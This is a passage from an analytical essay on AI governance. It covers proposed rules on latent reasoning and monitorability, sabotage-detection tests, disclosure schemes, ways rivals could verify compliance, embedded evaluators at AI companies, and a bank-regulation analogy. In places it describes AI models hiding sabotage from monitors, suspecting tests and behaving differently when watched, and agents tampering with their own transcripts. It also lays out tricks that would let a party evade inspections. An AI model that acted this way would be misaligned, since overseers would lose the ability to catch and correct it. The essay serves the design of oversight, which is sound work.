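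A harder disagreement is over what people can read. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many words at once and revises them over several rounds, each passing on internal numbers as well as text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model has 28.6 times the depth of the matching Gemma model if people cannot interpret what is passed on, but only 1.1 times if they can. When a model reasons in blends of several possible words, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count each blend as readable, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, so their figures could differ a thousandfold over 1,000 steps of reasoning.

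Sheffield and colleagues propose a common standard for such cases. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, and if the developer has neither added symbols without a known meaning nor retrained the model to use words as a code for something else. Applying this standard to an unfamiliar design would still take some judgment.

A developer could meet the standard and still end up with reasoning nobody can follow. The measured depth does not change if ordinary training garbles a model's chain of thought, or if the developer teaches the model to do several steps of reasoning in one pass. A developer could also train a shallow model on a deep model's answers, and Sheffield and colleagues warn that the shallow model might inherit some of the deep one's dangers.

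The limit could also catch harmless designs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high partly because every layer repeats a small balancing calculation many times. That calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could not hide a dangerous plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest a developer could explain such a case to an assessor. Such an exception is reasonable, but a rival would want to know who grants it.

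### A test that a model must pass

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a commitment based on test results in 2026. Developers would use a model inside the company only if testers had tried hard to get it to carry out difficult sabotage without a monitor catching it, and had failed. He argued that latent reasoning is bad almost entirely because it could make sabotage easier to hide. Some researchers expect other tools to expose sabotage just as well, and his proposal would let them use those tools and prove it.

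A developer whose model failed could improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement by the leading companies instead of a full ban.

One critic in the discussion that followed preferred a rule about design, because a test comes after a company has paid to train the model. Suppose the vendor has spent €50 million training its planner, and overseers catch only 93% of its misbehaviour. The vendor's staff will probably argue that the testers pushed the model harder than any customer would. Starting again with a new design would cost another €50 million, so they may offer a few days of extra training and a second test. The critic expected similar arguments over every new model, and thought the people who wanted to release it would keep winning.

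Korbak and colleagues had suggested an easier remedy for some cases. If a model becomes harder to monitor during training, its developer can go back to an earlier saved version. That would not help the vendor if the looping design itself made the model hard to monitor.

A vendor whose planner falls short of the standard could also pass by chance if it can retest. If overseers catch 93% of the planner's misbehaviour in the long run, they will catch at least 95 out of 100 cases in about 29% of tests. A vendor that ran four such tests, with new cases each time, would have about a 75% chance of passing at least one. The rule would have to limit the number of attempts or count the results of all of them.

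The critic also objected that tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour somebody already knows to look for, whereas a person reading a chain of thought may notice something unexpected. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into text. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of cases, though in most evaluations the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned this. If the translations are right, a model could behave well because it suspects a test, and overseers reading its reasoning would not know.

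Hubinger replied that a bad design is easier to keep out of the next model once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring. The critic answered that the evidence might arrive too late. A new design might leave the first model about as easy to monitor as its predecessor, but let later models improve faster at reasoning without writing it down. Several generations might pass before anyone noticed, and by then the company would have built its research around the design.

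Hubinger has a good point about persuasion, since a company is unlikely to give up a profitable design because of a suspicion. But his argument is strongest when developers can test a design on a small model first, and a small model may not show the problem. The critic preferred having both commitments, so that the limit on design would make the rule somewhat less dependent on the test.

### Publishing the evidence

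The critic was also interested in a version in which developers would publish their test results but not have to reach a pass mark. Developers would then have less reason to distort the tests, and could include newer tests that are too unreliable for deciding whether a company may use a model.

Redwood Research proposed a fuller scheme on 10 September 2026, a week after the release of GPT-6 Astra. It asks each company to do three things:

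- Report, with outside confirmation, the range of opaque serial depth across its most capable models.
- Share its evidence about how design and training affect monitorability, roughly every six months, and let outside experts examine the full results and run experiments of their own.
- Publish a policy on designs that allow more latent reasoning, including the evidence it would need before concluding that such a design was safe to monitor, and how it would weigh performance against monitorability.

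The scheme covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never releases. It would cover the internal models that European market rules might miss. Redwood also wants companies to show roughly how much of their research goes into such designs, so that outsiders can object before a company commits to one. Redwood acknowledges that depth does not fully measure how much agents can hide from people, because agents that share internal numbers may add little depth.

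Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest proposed four indicators in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a workshop paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They also wanted developers to give outside experts access to chains of thought. Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none had published all four indicators, although each indicator had been reported by at least one company. Davies and Bearman (2026) extended the audit to mid-October in a November update with the same title.

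| Indicator | What it measures | Disclosure by the three companies, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | How easily a person can read the chain of thought | Partial at all three |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used | Partial at all three |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor | Partial at all three |
| Uplift | How much a monitor improves when it can read the reasoning as well as see the actions | Full at all three |

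The update adds a fifth indicator, which combines outside access to the reasoning with details of the model's design. Each of the three companies provides only part of this.

If rivals published comparable figures on how easy their models are to monitor, and someone independent checked them, each could trust the other enough to follow the rule. Companies now define and measure these figures differently, so a rival cannot tell whether one model is easier to monitor than another.

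Davies and Bearman deliberately do not say which tests a company must use, partly because developers might tune their models to a known test. A pact would need at least some common tests, perhaps with questions that an outside body kept secret until the test. Without common tests, a company could publish every indicator but choose a test on which its planner did well. It could also report a good average that hid one kind of sabotage its monitor nearly always missed.

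Publishing models' chains of thought might make matters worse. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend it, because public attention could push companies to tidy up the reasoning. It recommends publishing test results and preferring designs that need written reasoning for long problems. But its advice on design applies only "all else equal", so a company could nearly always justify a different choice by pointing to some other difference between the designs.

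### Wording that covers plans

These proposals would need several additions to cover plans. A design rule could limit the grid's controller to accepting forty steps at a time, each with a stated purpose. Rivals could apply that rule in the same way, but a vendor could pack 500 settings into one "step". A disclosure rule could require vendors to publish the share of their plans that engineers understood. A vendor could raise that share by submitting thousands of trivial plans, and somebody would still have to decide what "understood" meant.

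A test rule would have to define understanding directly. For example, it could prohibit signatories from letting their systems carry out a plan until two engineers qualified to run the affected grid have studied the full plan and correctly answered eight out of ten questions about its purpose and effects. Someone independent of the vendor would set the questions.

Whether a plan passes the test could depend on who reads it. A vendor might prefer the people who built the planner, who would understand plans that baffled the engineers on duty. Davies and Bearman's 0-to-4 scale for readable reasoning measures whether a person with the same language skills as the user could follow the text unaided. That standard is too low for a grid, because someone can follow every sentence about a relay without knowing what happens when it trips. The reader should have the same qualifications as the people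 who would handle a failure. If those qualifications differ between two countries, both could give their engineers the same examination.

The reader must be a person, though an AI system would cost less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that researchers testing whether a model's reasoning is understandable usually use language models as readers, even though they should in principle use people. An AI reader could help find confusing plans early, but its approval would not show that a person could understand the plan.

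A deadline can turn understanding into a formality. An engineer who spent ten seconds on each of the 20,000 settings would need more than 55 hours to read them once. If the rule required only "an opportunity to review", the vendor could deliver the file on Friday evening and put it into use the next morning. A minimum reading time that rose with the length of the plan would prevent this and give vendors a reason to write shorter plans. For storms, the parties could agree in advance on a narrower set of emergency actions.

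Drafters could define understanding using an idea from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who suggest that people who understand something should be able to answer questions about it. They get stronger evidence by searching for questions that readers cannot answer even though the information is there. But it is easier to know what a system is doing than why. If a model writes that the answer is 8 and then that it is 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why. Engineers could likewise memorize all forty switching operations without seeing why the plan needs them, so some questions should ask what would go wrong without a particular step.

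If all ten questions were true-or-false, an engineer who guessed would get at least eight right about one time in 18, and a vendor with many plans could keep submitting them until one passed by luck. Questions that ask for a figure, such as a predicted load, would be much harder to guess.

An AI-written summary of a plan should not be enough on its own. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes showing people a model's reasoning from showing that the reasoning is faithful, and notes that OpenAI gives users only summaries of its reasoning models' chains of thought. A summary can also omit parts of the reasoning. Engineers could still use one to navigate a long plan, as long as the independent examiner based some of the questions on parts the summary left out.

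Even this wording leaves room for evasion. A vendor could coach engineers on likely questions, or split a dangerous plan into several harmless-looking ones and have different engineers approve each. The rule would have to treat plans that depend on one another as a single plan, which is hard to apply.

### Trying the wordings out

Astra is one real case for testing the three rules for readable reasoning. If Pachocki's figure for its depth is right, a design rule that used GPT-4 as the reference model would have allowed it. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were similar to GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models, and a limit based on them might have prohibited it.

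A test rule that forbade any substantial fall in monitorability would have blocked Astra's release, since OpenAI reported such a fall in its system card. But OpenAI measured the fall after it had trained the model. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI disclosed the fall and still released Astra, despite the damage to its reputation. They conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. The case suggests that a disclosure rule is the easiest to obey and the least likely to change what a company does, though the evidence comes from only one release by one company.

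A trial could compare the wordings before anyone signed a pact. For each wording, two rival vendors could judge the same 50 grid plans without seeing each other's verdicts. If they disagreed about 15 of the plans, the wording would be too vague. A third team could then try to get plans with hidden flaws approved, using any trick the wording permitted, and running the approved plans in a simulator would show how much damage they did.

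The wording that produces the most agreement might not prevent the most damage. Vendors would probably agree on whether nearly every plan met a forty-step limit, because anyone can count steps. But if the third team got most of its flawed plans past that limit and only a few past the engineers' questions, drafters would have good reason to prefer the questions and accept some disputes. They would also need to decide who scores the answers, since vendors scoring their own would be tempted to be lenient, just as banks using their own risk models are tempted to understate risk.

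## Whether a rival's compliance could be checked

Suppose the two grid vendors sign a pact under which neither system may carry out a plan until qualified engineers have passed an independent test on it. Vendor A still has to decide whether to believe that vendor B is complying. Verification is the means by which one party gains evidence that another is keeping an agreement. For this rule, an inspector would have to establish four claims about B:

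- The AI model that B declared is the one running.
- The engineers understand its plans.
- Its actions follow those plans.
- No undeclared system does the real work.

A rival could break one of these commitments and keep the rest. It could show inspectors a careful planner and later replace it with a faster one. Or it could openly run the careful planner, which produces a forty-step plan that everyone understands, while a second system changes thousands of battery and relay settings overnight through a maintenance connection.

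Two surveys describe most of the methods an inspector might use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six kinds of check on large-scale AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how governments could find each other's AI chips, detect forbidden training and confirm that a safety test used the right model. Both focus on large AI projects, so their methods suit some of the four claims better than others.

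| Claim | Main methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The declared model is running | Chip records, re-running a sample of its work, sealed computing | Both sides must trust the hardware |
| Engineers understand the plans | Independent tests, interviews | Somebody has to judge the content |
| Actions follow the plans | Tamper-evident logs compared with approved plans | Actions may be missing from the log |
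| No undeclared system does the real work | Chip counts, network monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers | A planner may need very few chips |

### Which model is running

B could start by giving the inspectors a fingerprint of its model, a short code calculated from all the model's parameters. Changing any parameter would change the fingerprint. The inspectors would not need to see the parameters, but they would need evidence that the planner on the grid had the same fingerprint.

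The chips could supply that evidence. Baker and colleagues describe security features that would make AI chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Some versions of these features are already common. In sealed computing, a related method, a chip runs only code that both sides have approved and hides the data from both. Scher and Thiergart explain that this could show that the model being tested is the one in use. But they warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Each chip signs its records with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could forge the records.

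B's records also have to be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can tell if B has changed them. Each entry in the log can include a fingerprint of the entry before it, and B sends the latest fingerprint to the inspectors every night. If B goes back and edits Tuesday's entry, every later fingerprint changes and no longer matches the inspectors' copies. This doesn't stop B from writing a false entry on Tuesday or leaving an action out.

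Inspectors could catch some false entries by running part of the work again:

1. B's log states that the declared model received a particular forecast at 14:05 and produced a particular plan.
2. After B has sent that day's fingerprint, the inspectors choose some entries at random.
3. B supplies the model and the original forecasts to a group of computers that both sides trust.
4. Those computers repeat the calculations and compare the results with the log.

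If B had used a different model, the results would usually differ. But the same model can also give slightly different answers to the same question, because chips do not always do arithmetic in the same order. Inspectors would have to remove that variation or decide how much to tolerate. B might also design its code or data to fool inspectors who re-run only part of the work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart call computers that both sides trust "a tall order".

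### Looking for undeclared systems

Chip accounting is the main way to look for work that B has not declared. Inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. B keeps a register of what every chip did, and inspectors check it with methods such as re-running recorded work. They then assess whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

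Suppose a rival, B, has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm how 7 million of these were used, 200,000 remain unexplained. If the rule forbids only training runs that need several million chip-hours, B is probably complying. But an AI grid planner might run on eight chips, using only 5,760 chip-hours a month, so B could run more than thirty undeclared planners in the unexplained time.

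Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips working for several months. They chose this scope partly so inspectors can leave smaller activities alone, but a legibility rule could require inspecting those too.

Monitoring the network has a similar drawback. Devices that both sides have examined could copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Inspectors could also limit the data that enters and leaves a group of, say, 128 chips. Scher and Thiergart find this limit especially promising because the chips could still answer questions in text but could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. But those text answers might include plans that humans can't understand, which a legibility rule would forbid.

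Power meters could also help. If a rival's declared work should use six megawatts and the meter shows seven, the rival may be running something else. But eight chips in a large data centre would barely change the reading.

Some undeclared chips may be kept at other sites. Servers around the world could establish a new chip's rough location by timing its replies to their signals. A chip that replied to a server in Frankfurt within four milliseconds could not be more than about 600 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. But this would locate only chips equipped to reply. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make the chips.

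People may be more likely than meters to reveal a small undeclared system. Inspectors can interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies, and a whistleblower programme can protect and reward employees who report a breach. How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If 20 people know and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If only three know, the chance is 14%. Training a leading model in secret would probably involve many people, but three engineers might be able to connect an undeclared planner to a grid.

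Inspectors need not prove a violation if a rival obstructs them. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, inspectors can presume that a party refusing to cooperate is hiding something. An AI pact could likewise treat a missing log or a refused interview as a breach in its own right.

### How ready the methods are

Both surveys rate the methods that rely on people as the most usable now. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as ready to implement, though they are uncertain how well these would work, and think staff-based checks could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect states could get around checks built into or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately, but the vast majority of the methods they cover need years of development. One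 exception might be a secure processor that attaches to an existing chip and records what the chip does. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years.

Both surveys assume that the cheater is a state that has ample resources and strongly wants to hide its breach. A company is usually a weaker opponent, since it has no intelligence service to forge records and cannot jail an employee who talks. Methods that would fail against a government might therefore work for a pact between the two grid vendors. Scher and Thiergart recommend more work on that easier case.

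These estimates deserve some caution. Baker and colleagues published their working paper before formal peer review, and based it on existing research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but many of the devices have not been built or tested against attack.

### Comparing actions with plans

To check that B's actions follow its plans, inspectors need the approved plans and a full log of the commands that reached the grid. A computer can do much of the comparison. If the plan is to open line 12 at 14:05, the log should show that command and no other. People have to judge the harder cases, such as whether an extra switching operation during a storm was a permitted emergency action.

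Inspectors can check a random sample of logged actions against their plans. If a share p of the logged actions depart from their plans, the chance that n random checks find at least one departure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Actions that depart from their plans | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

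If each check takes an engineer ten minutes, 300 checks take 50 hours, and 30,000 take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Sampling can therefore catch routine cheating quickly, but it is likely to miss rare departures, and one wrong command might cause a blackout. The inspectors would do better to check every change to critical relays and sample the rest.

The calculation assumes that the log is complete. If 1% of B's actions depart from their plans but B omits nine-tenths of those from the log, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of finding one. If B omits them all, no number of checks will find one. AI systems may also interfere with the records, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their transcripts during the Hugging Face break-in.

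The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every departure they see. If they recognise only half, they have about a 78% chance of finding at least one in 300 checks when p is 1%, and they need about 600 checks to reach 95%.

The inspectors must also choose individual actions at random, rather than whole days. Suppose the controller takes 1,000 actions a day and B breaks the rule all day on four days of the year, so that slightly more than 1% of the year's actions are violations. Inspectors who read the whole log for ten random days would check 10,000 actions but have only an 11% chance of picking at least one of the four days. A random sample of 300 actions from the whole year would be far more likely to include a violation.

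Compliance is easier to check on a power grid because every command has to end at a relay, switch or battery. That equipment can keep its own record, which the operator can compare with B's log. The operator could also fit a controller that accepts only commands belonging to an approved plan. An undeclared system could still make any plan, but its commands would be blocked unless it found another route to the equipment. A system that trades shares or directs research has no single point where a controller could block its commands in this way.

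### Checking understanding without exposing the plan

Inspectors can check a limit on computing by counting chips, without knowing what the computing was for, and two inspectors counting the same chips should get the same number. A rule that humans must be able to understand an AI's plans is harder to check, because an inspector has to examine each plan and judge whether the engineers understand it, and competent inspectors may disagree.

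Better hardware would not solve this. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing AI models is so immature that many important properties may remain hard to verify, even when everyone is sure the right model is being tested. Baker and colleagues note that confirming that someone obeyed a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose. An inspector could confirm that both engineers answered eight questions out of ten correctly and still not know whether the questions measured understanding, which depends on how well the drafters worded the rule.

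Checking whether humans can understand an AI's plans exposes more sensitive information than checking how much computation went into training it. A company can reveal how many calculations it used to train a model without revealing what the model learned. But a plan shown to inspectors can help an attacker. A military supply plan, for example, might show where an army intends to fight.

The best evidence would come from a neutral inspector, perhaps an engineer from a third country, who read the plans and questioned the people who had approved them. Unlike a fixed test, she could follow up on a strange answer. But she would see everything, and either side might suspect her of passing it on. To reduce that risk, the operator could withhold plans from her until they were six months old and much less useful to an attacker. Violations would then be detected later, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model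 of two racing firms, delay makes restraint harder to sustain.

A sealed computer could let an inspector test whether an operator's engineers understand a plan without showing her the plan. The operator would load the plan into the computer, which would run it through a simulator and produce questions, such as what the load on a certain line would be after the twentieth step. The operator's engineers, who already have permission to see the plan, would answer. The computer would release only their score and the plan's fingerprint, which the inspector would compare with the one in the controller's log. She would also have to watch the test to make sure nobody helped the engineers.

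Such a computer could easily check a predicted load, but judging an engineer's explanation of why the plan needs a particular switch would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day assess complex properties without revealing secrets, but this depends on favourable advances in AI. Both sides would also have to agree that the AI examiner was honest, which may be no easier than agreeing on a human examiner.

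Interviews reveal the least about the plans themselves and could start immediately. An inspector could ask each engineer separately how long they had to read the last plan, what they asked about it and when they last rejected one, without seeing any plans herself. If the engineers of a busy grid had rejected no plans in a year, she would have reason to look further. But engineers can rehearse their answers, and those who fear for their jobs may protect their employer.

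A neutral inspector who sees plans after a delay is probably the best way to check compliance for commercial grids. Armed forces would almost certainly refuse such an inspector, so a pact that covered military plans would have to rely on interviews and on sealed computers that neither side yet has good reason to trust.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies are now testing how much an outsider can see and report. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's. It said it cannot publish some safety information because doing so would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Sealed computing rests on the same idea, but uses a chip instead of human evaluators.

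The four assessors that OpenAI took on in November are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's published terms are the most extensive. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will send six people for four months and examine, among other questions, whether overseers could detect a model's reasoning about how to subvert its safeguards. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic, drawing on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and the agreement as Mowshowitz quotes it.

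| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed questions, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information whose release is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property |
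| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputes over redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The company said this information had a high risk of leaking. A model's architecture is the design of its network, including any loops that would let it reason without writing.

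The exclusion would be a serious problem for a rule that limited opaque serial depth, because METR could not see the design it was supposed to measure. It could only look for indirect signs, such as how well a model solves hard problems without a chain of thought. The exclusion would matter much less for a legibility rule, because an inspector can test whether engineers understand a plan without knowing how many layers the planner has.

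ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can receive source code, saved versions of models and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. These might reveal a model's design, but they do not guarantee that an assessor could check a design rule, because OpenAI can protect its intellectual property.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge because the assessors had very narrow access, only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved.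 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

These restrictions matter because interviews work best when the inspector chooses whom to talk to. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and a rival could at least learn of the refusal.

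The other assessments are narrower still. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. A pact between rivals would need someone to check that each party kept its commitments.

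### Redactions and independence

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Under such terms, a rival reading the summary could not tell whether something important was missing. OpenAI's terms have improved since the summer.

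Anthropic allowed more openness about its redactions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study separate from the new embedded programme, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would have exposed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster.

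A pact could still work if evidence is redacted, because a developer that wants to know whether its rival is complying may be satisfied with a clear verdict from an inspector it trusts. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a verdict on whether humans could understand an AI's plans depended on evidence like that, the developer would have to trust the inspector's judgement as well as their honesty.

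Whether A trusts the inspector will depend partly on who chose and paid her. Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is one of those evaluators. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

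METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on the goodwill of the companies, which give it access to their models and free use of them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected METR's judgement about which redactions to resist. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor central to its assessment.

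A pact could reduce this dependence by letting each vendor choose the other's inspector from an agreed list and paying all the inspectors from a common fund. B could then no longer punish a strict inspector by hiring someone else. The inspectors would also need to stay, because a six-week visit agreed in advance would give B time to put the careful planner back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns.

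### What four companies told METR about latent reasoning

METR has already assessed rival companies on something close to the design rule. For its report on February and March 2026, it examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, along with confidential information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them.

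A METR researcher's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a questionnaire that METR sent to four AI companies. One question was whether their models had architectures that let them think in "neuralese" instead of English. All four companies stated that they did not. METR's contacts passed the replies up the chain, and lawyers and communications staff looked at them before METR received an official response.

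METR could read the models' chains of thought and test how the models behaved. But the post presents the answer about neuralese as the companies' own statement and doesn't describe any inspection of the models' designs. METR's summary of what it received doesn't mention designs or source code either. The answer is therefore good evidence of what the four companies were willing to tell an assessor, but much weaker evidence of how their models worked.

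METR had little freedom to go further. It had to justify each question by linking it to the risk under study, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process. The researcher recalls a friend comparing this to a security audit in which the auditor cannot see the building's blueprints and has to ask whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. Companies could also withdraw silently at any time before they approved the release of their information.

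Nothing suggests that any company lied. The later reports that OpenAI had used recurrent depth concerned GPT-6 Astra, which was released six months after the assessment. A company might also honestly say that a looped model did not think in neuralese "instead of" English if the model still wrote out much of its reasoning. But a rival relying on the answer in September would have depended on information about older models and on a word that each company could interpret for itself.

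A better check would have used documents that existed before METR asked for them, since a company cannot easily tailor those to the question. METR had some documents of this kind in 2025, when Anthropic gave it internal materials, along with written answers and interviews with key staff, for a review of a risk report. To check for latent reasoning, an assessor could calculate opaque serial depth from the design documents and use the model's fingerprint to confirm that they described the model in use. The assessor could also repeat the check whenever the company changed models.

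### Agreements between companies and between states

Two American companies could arrange much of the checking by contract. They could admit the same inspectors, pay penalties for obstruction and take disputes to a court that both must obey. But neither could search the other's premises or force a third company to admit inspectors, and their inspectors would see only what the contract allowed.

Checking compliance would also depend on employees who felt safe talking to inspectors. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed for what it called mishandling sensitive information, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI says it did not fire the three for raising concerns. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a pact would need to specify what staff may tell an inspector, so that they do not have to guess.

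States can do much more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above a certain size, such as 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Countries that broke the rules would first face measures such as sanctions, and the penalties could escalate to disrupting their AI projects.

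The treaty would also prohibit groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, together they would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so the limit makes sense for training. But it would do little against a secret grid planner that needed only eight chips, which could legally be kept in an ordinary office.

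The part of the draft treaty closest to a legibility rule restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce it, because inspectors cannot count ideas. They would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

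Compliance with a rule limiting AI to plans humans can understand would be hard to check, because millions of people could connect an AI system to a company's software and let it act on a plan nobody has read. Inspectors would have to concentrate on a limited set of uses, such as power grids, weapons and AI research.

States also have better ways to cheat. A government can hide a data centre on a military base and threaten the families of people who might report it. Baker and colleagues therefore consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, and rely partly on each country's intelligence services, which can gather evidence without the other side's permission. They also warn that too much inspection could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. China would be very unlikely to accept American inspectors who could switch off its power grid over a plan they disliked.

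Planned Obsolescence argues that Plan A, the proposed US-China deal that would open AI research to outsiders, would remove much of the difficulty, because researchers at rival companies have the expertise and a strong incentive to find cheating and could look for it themselves. This would work very well for enforcing a rule about how developers design and train their models, but it would not show whether officers at a closed military headquarters had understood the plan they approved.

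### A trial with planted violations

The strongest evidence that a legibility rule can be verified would come from a trial in which someone deliberately breaks it. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and simulated attacks for their methods in general. For the grid, researchers could set up 20 simulated control rooms, each with real engineers and a planner, and have an expert team secretly break the rule in ten of them, chosen at random.

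The team would use a different trick in each control room where it broke the rule. It might replace the declared model, coach engineers to pass the test on a plan they had not understood, hide one departure from the plan among 10,000 actions, or run an undeclared planner on eight chips in another building. The inspectors would get only the access a wary rival would grant, so they could not read current plans. They would then say in which control rooms the team had broken the rule and how.

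If the inspectors caught all ten dishonest control rooms, their true detection rate would probably be at least 74%, because inspectors with a lower rate would catch all ten less than 5% of the time. A rate that high would make modest penalties much more effective. The inspectors would also have to clear nearly all the honest control rooms, because a few false accusations could end a pact as quickly as cheating. Another team would try to reconstruct the secret plans from everything the inspectors took away. No military would agree to the method if that team succeeded.

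If the inspectors caught swapped models, that would change little, because existing proposals already offer several ways to do it. Finding both the engineers coached to pass without understanding and the planner on eight chips would be much more impressive. If the inspectors found the engineers but missed the planner, a pact could still work for power grids by relying on controllers that reject unapproved commands. AI research inside a laboratory has no such controller, so rivals would still have to trust each other to comply.

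## What the Basel bank capital accords show

Competing banks have operated under a shared safety rule since 1988, although it limits how much they can lend and earn. The rule, the Basel Capital Accord, was issued by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators that cannot fine anyone or force a country to adopt its standards. The accord's history offers evidence about whether rivals would accept a legibility rule and what might happen to that rule once they had.

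### How a capital rule limits a bank

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money. Most of what the bank lends comes from depositors and other creditors, who expect to be repaid in full. When borrowers default, the shareholders bear the loss first, so a bank with more capital can survive bigger losses.

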